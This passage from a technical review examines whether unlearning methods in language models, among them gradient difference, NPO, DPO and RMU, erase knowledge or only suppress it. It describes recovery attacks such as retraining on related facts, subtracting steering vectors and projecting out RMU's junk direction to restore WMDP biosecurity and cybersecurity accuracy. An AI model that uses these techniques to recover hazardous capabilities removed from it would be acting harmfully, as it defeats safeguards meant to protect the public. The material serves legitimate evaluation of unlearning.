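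The toy model also suggests why training might mainly change the gate. Suppose unlearning pushes the outputs of $N$ facts towards zero by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (a v_i)^2$, and can change both the gate and the values. At the start, the gradient for the gate is $4N$, because every fact contributes to it, while the gradient for a single value is 2. In one step of plain gradient descent, the change to the gate therefore shrinks each output $4N$ times as much as the change to that fact's value does, which is 400 times as much with 100 facts.

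Adam removes most of this advantage because it moves all parameters at about the same speed. The gate and the values would shrink together until the outputs reached $\pm 0.2$, with the gate at about 0.17 and the values at about $\pm 1.17$. The values would lose about two fifths of their size but keep their signs, so raising the gate to about 1.7 would restore every fact. In this model, the knowledge survives either way.

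The toy model has no retain set. If a single gate controls both the facts to be forgotten and those to be kept, closing it raises the retain loss, so training has to produce something more selective. For a whole subject such as biosecurity, a gate that responds to the subject would be enough. TOFU's smallest task requires the model to forget 2 authors and keep 198 very similar ones, which takes much finer gates. A person's request to delete their data is more like the TOFU task. Still, fine-grained hiding doesn't rule out transfer. Deeb and Roger deliberately built a model that had to hide some birthdays and keep others of the same kind, and retraining on some of the hidden ones still restored the rest.

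### Predictions

If the argument is right, unlearning should leave several traces.

1. The change should be small and late in the network. Jain and colleagues could restore a counting model's old ability by pruning 5 to 15 neurons, and in a compiled model, pruning a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60%. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that a small change near the output scores can ruin accuracy while the earlier features remain intact. This prediction is already doubtful for large models, and RMU breaks it by design.

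2. The information should stay readable before the edit. A linear probe on the layers below the change should find it about as well as it did in the original model. A failed probe would be weak evidence of removal, though, especially with RMU, whose edit begins so early that the layers below it may not have computed much.

3. An unlearned model should relearn the lost knowledge faster than a control model that never had it. This is the most important test, since it doesn't depend on where the change is or what form it takes. If the control were just as fast over a range of settings, there would be little reason to think that the knowledge had survived.

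4. Relearning some facts should restore others that can't be inferred from them. This follows if many facts share a gate, but not if each has its own. It should therefore work better after unlearning a whole subject than after unlearning a few people's records.

5. Facts that a model learned in fine-tuning should be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that this is why retraining didn't bring back most of the birthdays they had added by fine-tuning, after two of the three unlearning methods they tried. The prediction follows less directly than the others, because a new birthday is new information and doesn't have to be a wrapper on anything.

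6. Large updates should break the account. At a high enough learning rate, or after enough requests in a row, the training should overwrite the knowledge itself, and brief relearning should no longer restore it. Other abilities would probably suffer too, since the training has no reason to confine the damage to the forget set.

The last prediction could make the account impossible to refute. If researchers treat the return of knowledge as proof of a wrapper, and its failure to return as proof that the update was too large, any result fits the account. They can avoid this by measuring the size of the update independently of the relearning result, for instance by how far the weights moved or how much the model's other abilities declined.

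## Where unlearning changes a model

If unlearning adds a wrapper, the change should be small and late in the network, and the information should stay readable in earlier layers. Tests mostly show that much of the information survives. Their results differ more on where the change is, partly because its location can be defined by changes in the weights, in the activations, or in how easily the answer can be recovered. Changing the weights in one layer may have little visible effect until many layers later, and a layer's activations can change a lot without making the answer any harder to recover from them.

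### Swapping parts between models

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, asked whether unlearning erases stored knowledge or changes how a model retrieves it. They applied DPO and gradient difference to LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. Their test uses the feed-forward step described earlier, in which neuron $i$ adds $m_i v_i$ to the activation, where the coefficient $m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$ depends on the input and the value vector $v_i$ is part of the weights. If value vectors store the knowledge, erasing it should change $v_i$, while blocking its retrieval should change only $m_i$.

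The test goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on text about the unwanted subject and save its activations.
2. Run the unlearned model on the same text, but overwrite its coefficients in chosen layers with the saved ones. Its value vectors stay as unlearning left them.
3. In a separate run, put the original value vectors back and let the unlearned model compute its own coefficients.
4. In another run, overwrite the output of the attention steps instead.

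After each swap, Hong and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two models' outputs had closed. Most of the unlearning effect came from the coefficients in the last layers, while the value vectors had hardly changed. They conclude that these methods change how the model retrieves the knowledge but don't erase it.

The wrapper account predicts this, but a swap in the last layers is weaker evidence than it looks. The saved coefficients result from the original model's whole computation, which has usually determined the answer by the last layers. Copying them may simply insert that answer into the unlearned model.

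*TULIP* (2026), a paper on choosing which layers to unlearn for each input, shows the problem in an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The experiment takes activations from a model trained on the facts to be forgotten and passes them to the remaining layers of an oracle model, which was never trained on those facts. From some layer onwards, the oracle can turn these activations into the right answer. A successful swap at those layers therefore doesn't show that the unlearned model kept the fact.

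This objection doesn't apply to the finding about value vectors, which concerns the unlearned model's own weights. But value vectors in the last layers may do little more than put an already determined answer into words, in which case there would be no reason for unlearning to change them.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) also finds the visible change near the end of the model, by estimating how much individual neurons in Llama-3.2 contribute to a fact before and after unlearning. After unlearning with gradient difference, neurons that had supported the fact lost influence only in the last layers. Other neurons began to work against the answer. These were mostly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

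Gradient training may end up changing late layers because edits there disturb other facts less. In *Behemoth* (2026), a small-scale study of editing synthetic facts, fine-tuning the final blocks changed the targeted facts as accurately as fine-tuning other blocks and preserved the remaining facts better. But when the researchers swapped activations, they found that the first attention layer and the middle feed-forward layers mattered most for recall, so the layers that are easiest to edit aren't necessarily the ones the model relies on most to recall a fact.

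### How similar are the representations?

Another way to locate a change is to compare a model's activations layer by layer before and after unlearning. Xu and colleagues did this with Yi-6B, which had unlearned a set of scientific abstracts and program code by gradient ascent.

One of their measures is PCA similarity. They run many inputs through both models, use principal component analysis to find the direction in which each model's activations vary most at each layer, and take the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A value of 1 means that the activations of both models vary most along the same line. Another measure, PCA shift, tracks how far the activations have moved within the plane of the original model's two main directions.

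Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the pattern of similarities between inputs. First subtract the average activation, so that each input's vector is measured from the centre of the group. Then make a table $K$ for the original model, in which $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$, and a table $K'$ for the unlearned model. CKA measures how well the tables match:

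$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}'^2}}.$$

It is 1 if the same inputs are close together and the same inputs are far apart in both models, up to an overall scale.

After a single unlearning request, CKA and PCA similarity stayed near 1.0 in every layer, and the PCA shifts were minimal. PCA similarity dipped slightly, and only in the shallow and final layers. The change was therefore small, as predicted, but not clearly concentrated in the late layers.

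The unlearning was also mild. Across the four learning rates that Xu and colleagues tried, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, and accuracy on the retain set fell too. A model that has lost so little should look much like the original.

CKA can also miss a change that matters for wrappers, because it subtracts each neuron's average before comparing activations. If unlearning adds the same vector to the activations for every input, that vector disappears from the comparison. Suppose a neuron has the values 1, 2 and 3 on three questions before unlearning, and 11, 12 and 13 afterwards. Subtracting the average gives −1, 0 and 1 in both cases, so CKA is exactly 1, although the next layer now receives very different input. PCA shift can detect such a vector, but only the part of it that lies in the plane of the two main directions.

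*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested whether CKA can detect knowledge by comparing 30 small models trained on data that included TOFU's forget set with 30 trained on data without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups, CKA scored 0.648. High similarity to the original model is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is still there, although it rules out large-scale damage.

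### One suppression signal for several languages

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on TOFU's fictional authors in one language, then used DPO to make the models prefer "I don't know" to the true answers for 1% of those authors. They measured the cosine similarity between the activations at the last token of each question before and after unlearning. Similarity stayed high through the early and middle layers and fell in the later ones.

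This looks like a late wrapper, but cosine similarity can make early layers look more alike than they are. In these models, all activations share a large common component, so even unrelated questions have similar activations. If two vectors share a component of length 10 and each also has its own component of length 1, with all three components mutually perpendicular, their cosine is $100/101 \approx 0.99$, even though the two smaller components have nothing in common.

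Principal component analysis, which removes the common part of the activations, gave a more mixed result. For Chinese questions, the activations of the fine-tuned and unlearned Qwen models formed separate clusters as early as layer 10. For English questions, the two models' activations stayed in one broad cluster, but their vectors for the same question were some distance apart.

The effects across languages also don't fit a purely late change. A Qwen model that had learned the authors in Turkish scored 99 on Turkish questions and only 11 on English ones, on a measure of whether answers match the truth in meaning. Unlearning in English still lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. If unlearning had acted only on the layers that put an answer into English, Turkish answers should have been mostly unaffected. But the effect was much weaker between other pairs of languages, and unlearning in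 English did not change the Chinese score of a model trained in Chinese.

Xiang and colleagues then tried to reverse the unlearning without further training. They made a second unlearned version of the fine-tuned model, this one meant to forget a different group of authors. At each layer, they averaged the difference between this version's activations and the fine-tuned model's on English questions to get a vector. They subtracted these vectors from the first unlearned model's activations at three neighbouring layers and asked the model about the authors it had supposedly forgotten.

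The English vectors restored about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random vectors of the same size restored much less. The English vectors also helped with the other languages, particularly Chinese. The pattern was the same for models that had unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO.

The vectors came from unlearning other authors, so they can't have supplied the missing facts. The unlearned model must still have had those facts, and unlearning one group of authors must have pushed the activations in much the same direction as unlearning another. This resembles the shared gate in the earlier toy model. The percentages are upper limits because Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the vectors on the forget set. In Qwen, about half of the loss remained, which could mean real removal or suppression that a single direction doesn't capture.

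### Giving the unlearned activations to the original model

Lee, Kim and Jo also propose a measure that needs no additional training. They copy activations in the other direction, from the unlearned model into the original, which retains the facts and can use any traces of them left in those activations. If the original model still gives the right answer, the unlearned model's activations must still carry the information.

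They apply this to the part of each answer that contains the fact, such as a name or a date. At each layer $l$, they first copy in activations from a model that trained only on the retain set, and record how far the log-probability of the fact falls. Call this loss $D_l^{\text{ret}}$. They then do the same with the unlearned model to get $D_l^{\text{unl}}$. The depth score is

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l D_l^{\text{ret}} \cdot \text{clip}\!\left(D_l^{\text{unl}} / D_l^{\text{ret}},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l D_l^{\text{ret}}},$$

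where the clip keeps each ratio between 0 and 1, and the sums leave out layers where $D_l^{\text{ret}}$ is 0.05 or less. If no ratio needs clipping, the score is simply the total loss from the unlearned model's activations as a share of the total loss from a model that never knew the facts. A score of 0 means that the information is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retain-only model. A model that had never seen half of the forget set scored 0.496, which is about right, and the score separated the two groups of 30 models almost perfectly, at 0.971.

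They used it on 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives each method's score at the settings that did best on the other tests of forgetting, privacy and general ability.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | imitate its own predictions, adjusted away from the forget set | 0.87 |
| AltPO | prefer a plausible alternative answer | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | as NPO, but without the reference model | 0.74 |
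| IdkDPO | prefer "I don't know" to the true answer | 0.69 |
| RMU | send activations to a random point | 0.67 |
| NPO | make the true answer less likely than before | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | ascend on the forget set, descend on the retain set | 0.52 |
| IdkNLL | answer "I don't know" | 0.25 |

A score of 0.77 best separated models with the knowledge from models without it, and six of the eight methods scored below it, like models that still have the knowledge. But most of the scores are far from zero. A wrapper confined to the last few layers would leave the earlier activations nearly intact and get a low score, as IdkNLL does. The other methods seem to change earlier layers too, at least for facts that the model learned in fine-tuning, which is what TOFU tests. The score also depends on the settings, and NPO's rose by 0.2 when its learning rate went from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5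 \times 10^{-5}$.

Depth also varied within a single model. One IdkNLL model scored 0.076 overall, but 0.624 on the 21 yes-or-no questions and at most 0.05 on every other kind. Those 21 questions, out of 361, account for almost half of the overall score. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but has no particular relation to a person's name or a book title, so learning to say it changes only the output when the answer is a name or title.

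The low scores for "I don't know" training may also be partly due to how they were measured. The models receive the question and the true answer up to the point where the fact appears. A model that has learned to start its reply with "I don't know" would not write that part of the answer itself, and the training may barely affect what it predicts when the text is supplied. In that case the training would still be suppressing the fact, but starting the answer for the model would be a very easy way around it.

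The logit lens can also make suppression look like removal. It applies the model's final matrix to a middle layer's activations to see which token they point to. In one example, it indicated that an IdkDPO model's layers 7 to 13 had completely lost the information behind the answer "historical fiction". But when Lee, Kim and Jo copied the activations from those layers into the original model, the loss was at most 23% of what the retain-only model's activations caused. Unlearning had apparently changed the information into a form that the final matrix could no longer decode but the original model's remaining layers could still use.

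### Probes for memorised text

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used linear probes instead. They trained a four-layer transformer to recall one injected sentence, then applied five published unlearning methods. All but gradient ascent stopped the model from producing the sentence, but after each method a probe still distinguished it with 1.000 accuracy. Editing only the attention head that a causal analysis had identified as responsible for the recall also stopped the model from producing the sentence, and the probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000.

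A perfect score is weaker evidence here than it seems. Rupa and Andy point out that a probe trained on one memorised text and one control text scores 1.000 on every model, because it can learn to recognise the words. In their better test, they train the probe on several memorised passages and evaluate it on a held-out one, so it has to detect something that memorised passages have in common. On a version of the small model with nine secrets, a weight-editing method called MEMIT reduced the probability of recall from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, but the probe again scored 1.000. The best score for a model that had never memorised the secrets was 0.661.

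The evidence from a real pretrained model is much weaker. Rupa and Andy ran gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and "I don't know" training on Pythia-70M, a small language model that can recite the MIT software licence. Afterwards the probe's accuracy at the deepest layer was 0.857 for RMU and 0.929 for the other three methods, which matched the original model. These numbers are 12/14 and 13/14, so the test probably involved only seven memorised passages and seven controls. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the best accuracy over five layers reached 0.929 or more about 5% of the time. Even the original model didn't score above 0.929, so the test can't show much about what unlearning left behind.

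A probe that still works also doesn't show that the model can still recite the text. Rupa and Andy deleted the direction that the probe relied on at the layer where the signal was strongest. The probe's advantage there over a baseline that involves no memorised text fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model recited almost as well as before. The probe detects something largely separate from what produces the words, so its signal could survive even if the model could no longer recite the text.

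### How RMU works

RMU is the hardest case for the wrapper account because its edit comes so early. Its loss helps explain what it does. Write the activation for a forget-set text as $\bar{h} + s$, where $\bar{h}$ is the average over all such texts and $s$ is the part specific to this one. The forget term then splits exactly in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\| h - c\,u \|^2 = \| \bar{h} - c\,u \|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\| s \|^2.$$

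Training can reduce the first part by adding the same vector to the activation of every dangerous text. The second part is harder to reduce because each text's activation needs a different change. When $c$ is large, the first part also makes up most of the loss, so training will probably reduce it first and may never reduce the second part much.

An informal 2024 experiment found a very similar pattern in Zephyr-7B. On dangerous prompts, the original and RMU models had nearly the same activations up to the layer where RMU applies its loss. At that layer they suddenly diverged, and the RMU model's activations became much larger in magnitude. In effect, the RMU model added a large junk vector on dangerous subjects, and its output became gibberish.

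The junk can hide information without deleting it. Most transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before every attention and feed-forward step. If the useful part of an activation has length 1 and the junk adds a perpendicular part of length 10, the useful part reaches later layers at only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about a tenth, of its usual strength. Those layers also receive a strong signal that was absent in pretraining.

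To undo this, the experimenters averaged the difference between the two models' activations over a handful of dangerous prompts. This gave them an estimate $\hat{u}$ of the junk direction, and they removed it at every layer:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}.$$

The RMU model became coherent again. On the WMDP questions, it recovered about 71% of the accuracy it had lost in biosecurity and about 45% in cybersecurity. If RMU had reduced its accuracy to 25%, the level of random guessing, the recovered model would score roughly 54% and 33%, compared with 65.5% and 42.9% for the original model. But the recovered model still got some answers wrong. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a particular drug, the original model named one, while the recovered model answered that none was known.

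So RMU also has a deeper effect that removing the junk direction doesn't reverse. This may be because RMU changed only the value vectors of feed-forward neurons in this model. Neurons that respond to dangerous subjects may now write junk instead, so removing the junk direction would remove their output without restoring what they used to contribute. Preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

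The unrecovered part might also be smaller than it looks, since $\hat{u}$ was a rough estimate from a few prompts. An average direction also can't capture distortions that differ between prompts. The experiment took only a few days and covered one pair of models, so the percentages are rough. Even if the deeper effect is real damage, it is limited to the few layers that RMU edits.

Lee, Kim and Jo's measure, like the probes that Deeb and Roger discuss, can miss knowledge that survives in an RMU model. They copy junk into the original model, which then fails for the same reason as the RMU model, so RMU's score of 0.67 may overstate how much knowledge the method removed.

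### In what sense the change is thin

The wrappers in the counting models were thin in that they involved few neurons, sat late in the network and were easy to undo. In unlearned language models, these properties don't always occur together. Hong and colleagues found the effect concentrated near the output, but the depth scores suggest that most methods also disturb the middle layers, and RMU is designed to work from early layers. Unlearning edits are therefore not generally confined to late layers, and a search of only the last few layers can't be relied on to find them.

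In a more useful sense, an edit is "thin" if a person can bring back the hidden facts while knowing little about them. If unlearning had really erased the facts, restoring them would require the facts themselves. The vectors in Xiang and colleagues' experiment contained nothing about the forgotten authors, yet they brought back about half of the lost performance in one model and nearly all of it in another. In this sense the DPO edit was thin even where it reached the middle layers. The RMU experiment is similar, since one average direction per subject can't hold the answers to a set of exam questions. But finding that direction required the original model, which someone trying to recover the knowledge may not have.

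By this standard, thinness is a matter of degree, and it can differ between models that go through the same unlearning procedure, as Qwen and Gemma did. Half of the loss in Qwen and more than half of the cybersecurity loss in Zephyr remained after these interventions, and neither experiment can show whether the unrecovered capability is gone or is suppressed in some less uniform way.

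## How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

The speed at which unlearned knowledge returns means little without a baseline. The counting and story experiments used control models that had never had the ability. Such a control is expensive for a large language model because it requires pretraining a second model on text without the unwanted knowledge.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on others that the retraining data can't teach. Suppose a model has unlearned many dates, including the year *Pac-Man* came out, and someone retrains it on the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. If the model can then give the year for *Pac-Man*, that date must have been in its weights all along, however fast the first date came back.

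Relearning speed is also a poor test of removal because some methods deliberately make fine-tuning slower, which would look like successful removal. Deeb and Roger instead treat speed as the right measure of how easily someone with the weights could make the model useful for the unwanted task again.

### Retraining on independent facts

Their test starts with a set of facts that the model knows and that say almost nothing about one another. The researcher splits the facts at random into a training part $T$ and a validation part $V$, and applies the unlearning method to both. An attacker then gets the unlearned weights and the facts in $T$, and tries to recover the facts in $V$. The best unlearning method is the one that leaves the strongest attacker with the least:

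$$U^* = \arg\min_{U}\, \max_{\text{Attack}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T \cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right].$$

Here $U_{T \cup V}(\theta)$ is the model after unlearning, and the average is over different splits of the facts. Deeb and Roger use one attack, fine-tuning the unlearned model on $T$, so the result is a lower limit on what an attacker could recover. High accuracy on $V$ shows that the information survived, but low accuracy could mean either that it was removed or that the attack was too weak.

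They built four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | Source of the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Years | major events of the 20th century and their dates | pretraining |
| MMLU | exam questions in ten groups of subjects with little overlap | pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | biosecurity and cybersecurity questions | pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | randomly generated names and years of birth | fine-tuning |

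To make WMDP-Deduped, Deeb and Roger removed the skill-based questions from WMDP and any question that looked too similar to another, which left 785 of 3,260. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on the other 157. For MMLU, they took the test questions from a different group of subjects than the retraining questions and used the five remaining groups as the retain set.

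Most experiments used Llama 3 8B and one of three unlearning methods, which were gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For the last, the researchers turned every incorrect option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and trained the model on it. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain questions fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

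Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used four-option multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't do well just by making the model worse at one format. Retraining made six passes through the 628 questions at each of six learning rates, from $10^{-7}$ to $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. The score was the best accuracy on $V$, averaged over two different splits.

### The recovery rate

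Retraining on multiple-choice questions can raise any model's score a little, because the model gets used to the format. Deeb and Roger therefore retrain the original model too, and define

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

A rate of 100% means that retraining has made the unlearned model as good as one that never went through unlearning.

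RMU and gradient difference clearly lowered accuracy, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After retraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets of pretrained knowledge. The retraining data contained none of the test facts, so most of the knowledge that unlearning had removed from the model's answers was still in its weights. Deeb and Roger also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

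Deeb and Roger tested whether the retain loss protects the knowledge by stopping the method from changing the weights enough. They weakened the retain term of RMU step by step on the Years dataset. At the strongest setting, accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing among four options, but retraining still brought accuracy on the forgotten dates back to a high level. Retraining often restored the forgotten facts even with no retain loss. So damaging a model badly doesn't ensure that it loses the targeted knowledge, at least at the update sizes in these runs.

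The test is valid only to the extent that $T$ teaches nothing about $V$. Nobody can check this directly for the three pretrained datasets, because no version of Llama 3 lacks those facts. Some MMLU questions can also be answered by reasoning, so part of the accuracy recovered on MMLU may come from a general ability that unlearning had suppressed. But leakage from $T$ to $V$ should differ across the datasets. Related dates might help a model guess another date, while questions on one subject should help very little with an unrelated one. Recovery was high on all three datasets, so leakage is unlikely to explain most of it.

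### The floor set by guessing

A model that knows nothing still answers a quarter of four-option questions correctly, so the recovery rate never falls to zero. If the original model's accuracy after retraining is $A$, a model with no trace of the facts has an expected recovery rate of

$$\frac{0.25}{A}.$$

To see how much knowledge a recovery rate stands for, we can take out the guessing in both models. With the earlier assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the share of the original knowledge that returned is

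$$\frac{R A - 0.25}{A - 0.25},$$

where $R$ is the recovery rate. The table applies both formulas to three possible values of $A$.

| Accuracy of the original model | Recovery rate of a model that only guesses | Knowledge returned when the recovery rate is 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% |
| 70% | 36% | 81% |
| 90% | 28% | 83% |

The correction weakens the main result a little, but at least three quarters of the knowledge still came back in each case. The correction matters much more when recovery rates are low. A recovery rate of 35% may mean that almost none of the knowledge survived, even though it sounds like a third did.

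The measurements are also noisy. With two runs of 157 questions each, Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty on each accuracy at up to 5.5 points either way. Choosing the best of several learning rates and passes by accuracy on $V$ itself also inflates the results. The original model is retrained too, which should cancel much of this inflation when both models know the answers. It cancels less when the unlearned model is guessing, because chance can then raise its score more.

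### Facts from fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger got a very different result on Random Birthdays, a set of invented people and their years of birth. They fine-tuned the model on these facts, applied unlearning, then retrained it on four fifths of them. Recovery was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers.

For this dataset they could also run a control that the others lack. They took a Llama model that had never seen any of the birthdays, retrained it on $T$, and tested it on $V$. Its highest accuracy was 31.2%, which chance alone could produce. The standard error for a model guessing on 157 questions is about 3.5 points, and the best of 36 independent readings (six learning rates times six passes) would on average be about two standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, or roughly 32%.

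In a related experiment, the fine-tuned model knew 98% of the birthdays. If the original model did about as well here, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of 34%, and the model that had never seen the birthdays would have a recovery rate of 32%. The two methods therefore left little or nothing that retraining could bring back.

Deeb and Roger link this result to the counting experiments, although a newly learned birthday doesn't have to be a wrapper over an existing capability. In both cases, the idea is that a short round of training changes the weights in a limited way, which another short round can undo.

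The result would look the same if gradient difference and wrong answers had hidden each birthday separately instead of erasing it, because retraining on some birthdays wouldn't help with the rest. This ambiguity probably doesn't arise for RMU because it works on whole subjects. Deeb and Roger found that RMU did better than gradient difference when the unlearning text was on the same subject as the test but didn't necessarily contain the same facts. If RMU pushes the activations for all the birthdays towards the same random point, retraining on some of them should undo most of the damage to the others.

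The birthday result also changed after a correction to the dataset. An earlier version contained a few duplicate names with different years of birth, and with that version, retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result for gradient difference and wrong answers reversed. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much, and they note that they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

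Some independent evidence suggests that models store memories from fine-tuning differently from those formed in pretraining. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it could recite an invented sentence containing a launch code. They then tested the sentence with a probe trained to recognise passages the model had memorised in pretraining. At nearly every depth the probe scored exactly 0.500, which is chance. But most of the pretrained passages were software licences and similar boilerplate, so the probe may have learned something particular to that kind of text. Rupa and Andy also injected five secrets at once and looked for a feature they shared, but found none.

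### Benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts

The birthday result strengthens the earlier doubt about TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger conclude that testing on fine-tuned facts may overestimate how robust an unlearning method is, and they recommend testing on knowledge from pretraining.

TOFU is still useful despite this bias, because a method that fails there is unlikely to do better on facts that are harder to remove. Some methods do fail on it. Xiang and colleagues recovered much of what their models had unlearned about TOFU's fictional authors without any retraining. Fine-tuned facts can therefore survive unlearning too, so the low recovery of birthdays after two methods doesn't generalize to all such facts.

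TOFU, a benchmark of fine-tuned facts, is more realistic than WMDP for a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages and later has to delete one customer's data. But TOFU is a poor guide to whether a model can lose what it learned about pathogens from a web-scale corpus.

### A model built to hide facts

To check that their test could detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly had some. They fine-tuned it on the random birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze the first half instead and ran gradient difference on the second half. The unlearning therefore could not have erased the birthdays from the first half, where the model had learned them.

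They also tried to make the hiding as selective as possible. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model had to suppress some people's birth years and still give other people's, with only the names to tell the two groups apart. Getting this to work took many attempts and a loss computed only on the digits of the year.

The best version answered 35% of the questions about forgotten birthdays and 82% of those about retained ones. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%, about the same as for the retained ones, without repeated attempts. Both groups remained below 98%, probably because the unlearning caused general damage and not because the test missed hidden facts.

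After gradient difference was used to unlearn birthdays, few of them returned in the experiment where it could change all the layers, but nearly all returned in the one where it could change only the later layers. The simplest explanation is that the unrestricted version changed the weights where fine-tuning had stored the birthdays. But the two experiments also used different retain sets and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restricting the layers.

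The constructed case also doesn't prove that the test would detect every kind of hiding. Retraining on $T$ would still miss facts that each have their own gate, as in the toy model.

Deeb and Roger's selective model may instead have learned to recognise each name on the forget list separately and then used a single shared mechanism to suppress the answers. Retraining on some names would then weaken that mechanism and bring back the answers for all the others. The experiment shows that selective hiding can be easy to undo, but not whether it would still be easy if each fact were suppressed separately. There is no obvious reason why gradient-based training would produce separate suppression for every fact unless someone designed a method to do it.

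### Relearning after a single request

Xu and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary relearning. After Yi-6B had unlearned a set of scientific abstracts and program code, they fine-tuned it once on the whole forget set. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. They report that fine-tuning brought forget accuracy back to about 77% for models unlearned using either gradient ascent with a Kullback–Leibler retain term or random labels.

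The paper describes unlearning's effect on the retain set as a modest drop of 2–5%, but its detailed results don't support this for every method. The ranges below cover the four learning rates tested.

| Method | Points lost on the forget set | Points lost on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 13.5 to 20.7 | 11.5 to 16.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a Kullback–Leibler term | 7.9 to 12.7 | 7.0 to 12.8 |
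| Random labels | 1.2 to 4.6 | 0.8 to 3.4 |

Plain gradient ascent reduced the model's accuracy on the text it was supposed to keep almost as much as on the text it was supposed to forget. Xu and colleagues classify single unlearning as "non-catastrophic", which by their definition requires accuracy on the retain set to stay about the same. Unlearning with random labels meets that requirement, but gradient ascent does not.

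Random labels had lowered forget accuracy only to between 74.3% and 77.7%, so a return to about 77% is hardly a recovery, and at the lowest learning rate there was nothing to recover. Accuracy rose more after gradient ascent with the extra term, from between 66.2% and 71.0%, so that result is better evidence that unlearned knowledge returns.

Still, this test is much weaker than the one with independent facts. The researchers tested the model on the same text it had relearned from, and they had no control model that had never seen the text. A model that had truly lost the abstracts might also have gained some accuracy from one pass over them, and we can't tell from this setup how much.

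Although relearning used only the forget set, accuracy on the retain set also recovered, in most runs to within about half a point of the original 65.5%. This recovery resembles the transfer from $T$ to $V$. Gradient ascent had apparently suppressed a general ability to model such text, and a little ordinary training restored it. However, the retain set is the same kind of material as the forget set, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format.

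Xu and colleagues also compared different relearning datasets, each the same size as the forget set. The forget set itself restored performance fastest, while retain data and unrelated text worked more slowly. They report that even 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance in their main experiments. This result is closer to a test on independent facts, since the model recovered on text that wasn't in the relearning data, but nobody had checked that the abstracts share no information.

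Which data source restores the knowledge fastest doesn't settle whether it was hidden or removed, because the forget set would be fastest in both cases. If the knowledge was removed, the forget set teaches the missing content. If a gate was hiding it, only examples that pass through the gate produce a gradient that opens it. Retain data and unrelated text also restored knowledge, which favours hiding because neither contains the forgotten passages.

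Earlier studies that Xu and colleagues review point the same way. Light fine-tuning on harmless-looking text can bring back suppressed behaviour, and a 2026 study suggests that sharing the forgotten material's sentence structure matters more than sharing its topic. That would be odd if relearning worked by teaching the facts again. Researchers have seen similar recovery in image classifiers that had forgotten a class and in image generators from which a concept had supposedly been erased.

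### One to three steps

The fastest recoveries come from the small transformer into which Rupa and Andy injected one secret sentence. They suppressed the sentence by editing different parts of the network, then trained each edited model on that sentence and counted the steps until the model gave it a probability above 0.90.

| Part of the network edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
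| None | 2 |
| Value matrix of the attention head | 1 |
| Feed-forward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feed-forward block | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns in a single step was never removed. They may be right, but these results don't show it. The unedited model could already recite the secret, so it should have needed no steps, yet its count was two. This suggests that the procedure can't resolve differences of about one step, and every edited model is within one step of the unedited one. The comparison also lacks a model that had never learned the secret. A small network trained directly on a single sentence might need only a few steps to learn it from scratch.

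A second test did include such a control, in which the models trained for 50 steps on ordinary background text that didn't contain the secret. The edited model never gave the secret a probability above 0.0026, and a randomly initialised network stayed below 0.016. So the secret didn't come back without direct training on it.

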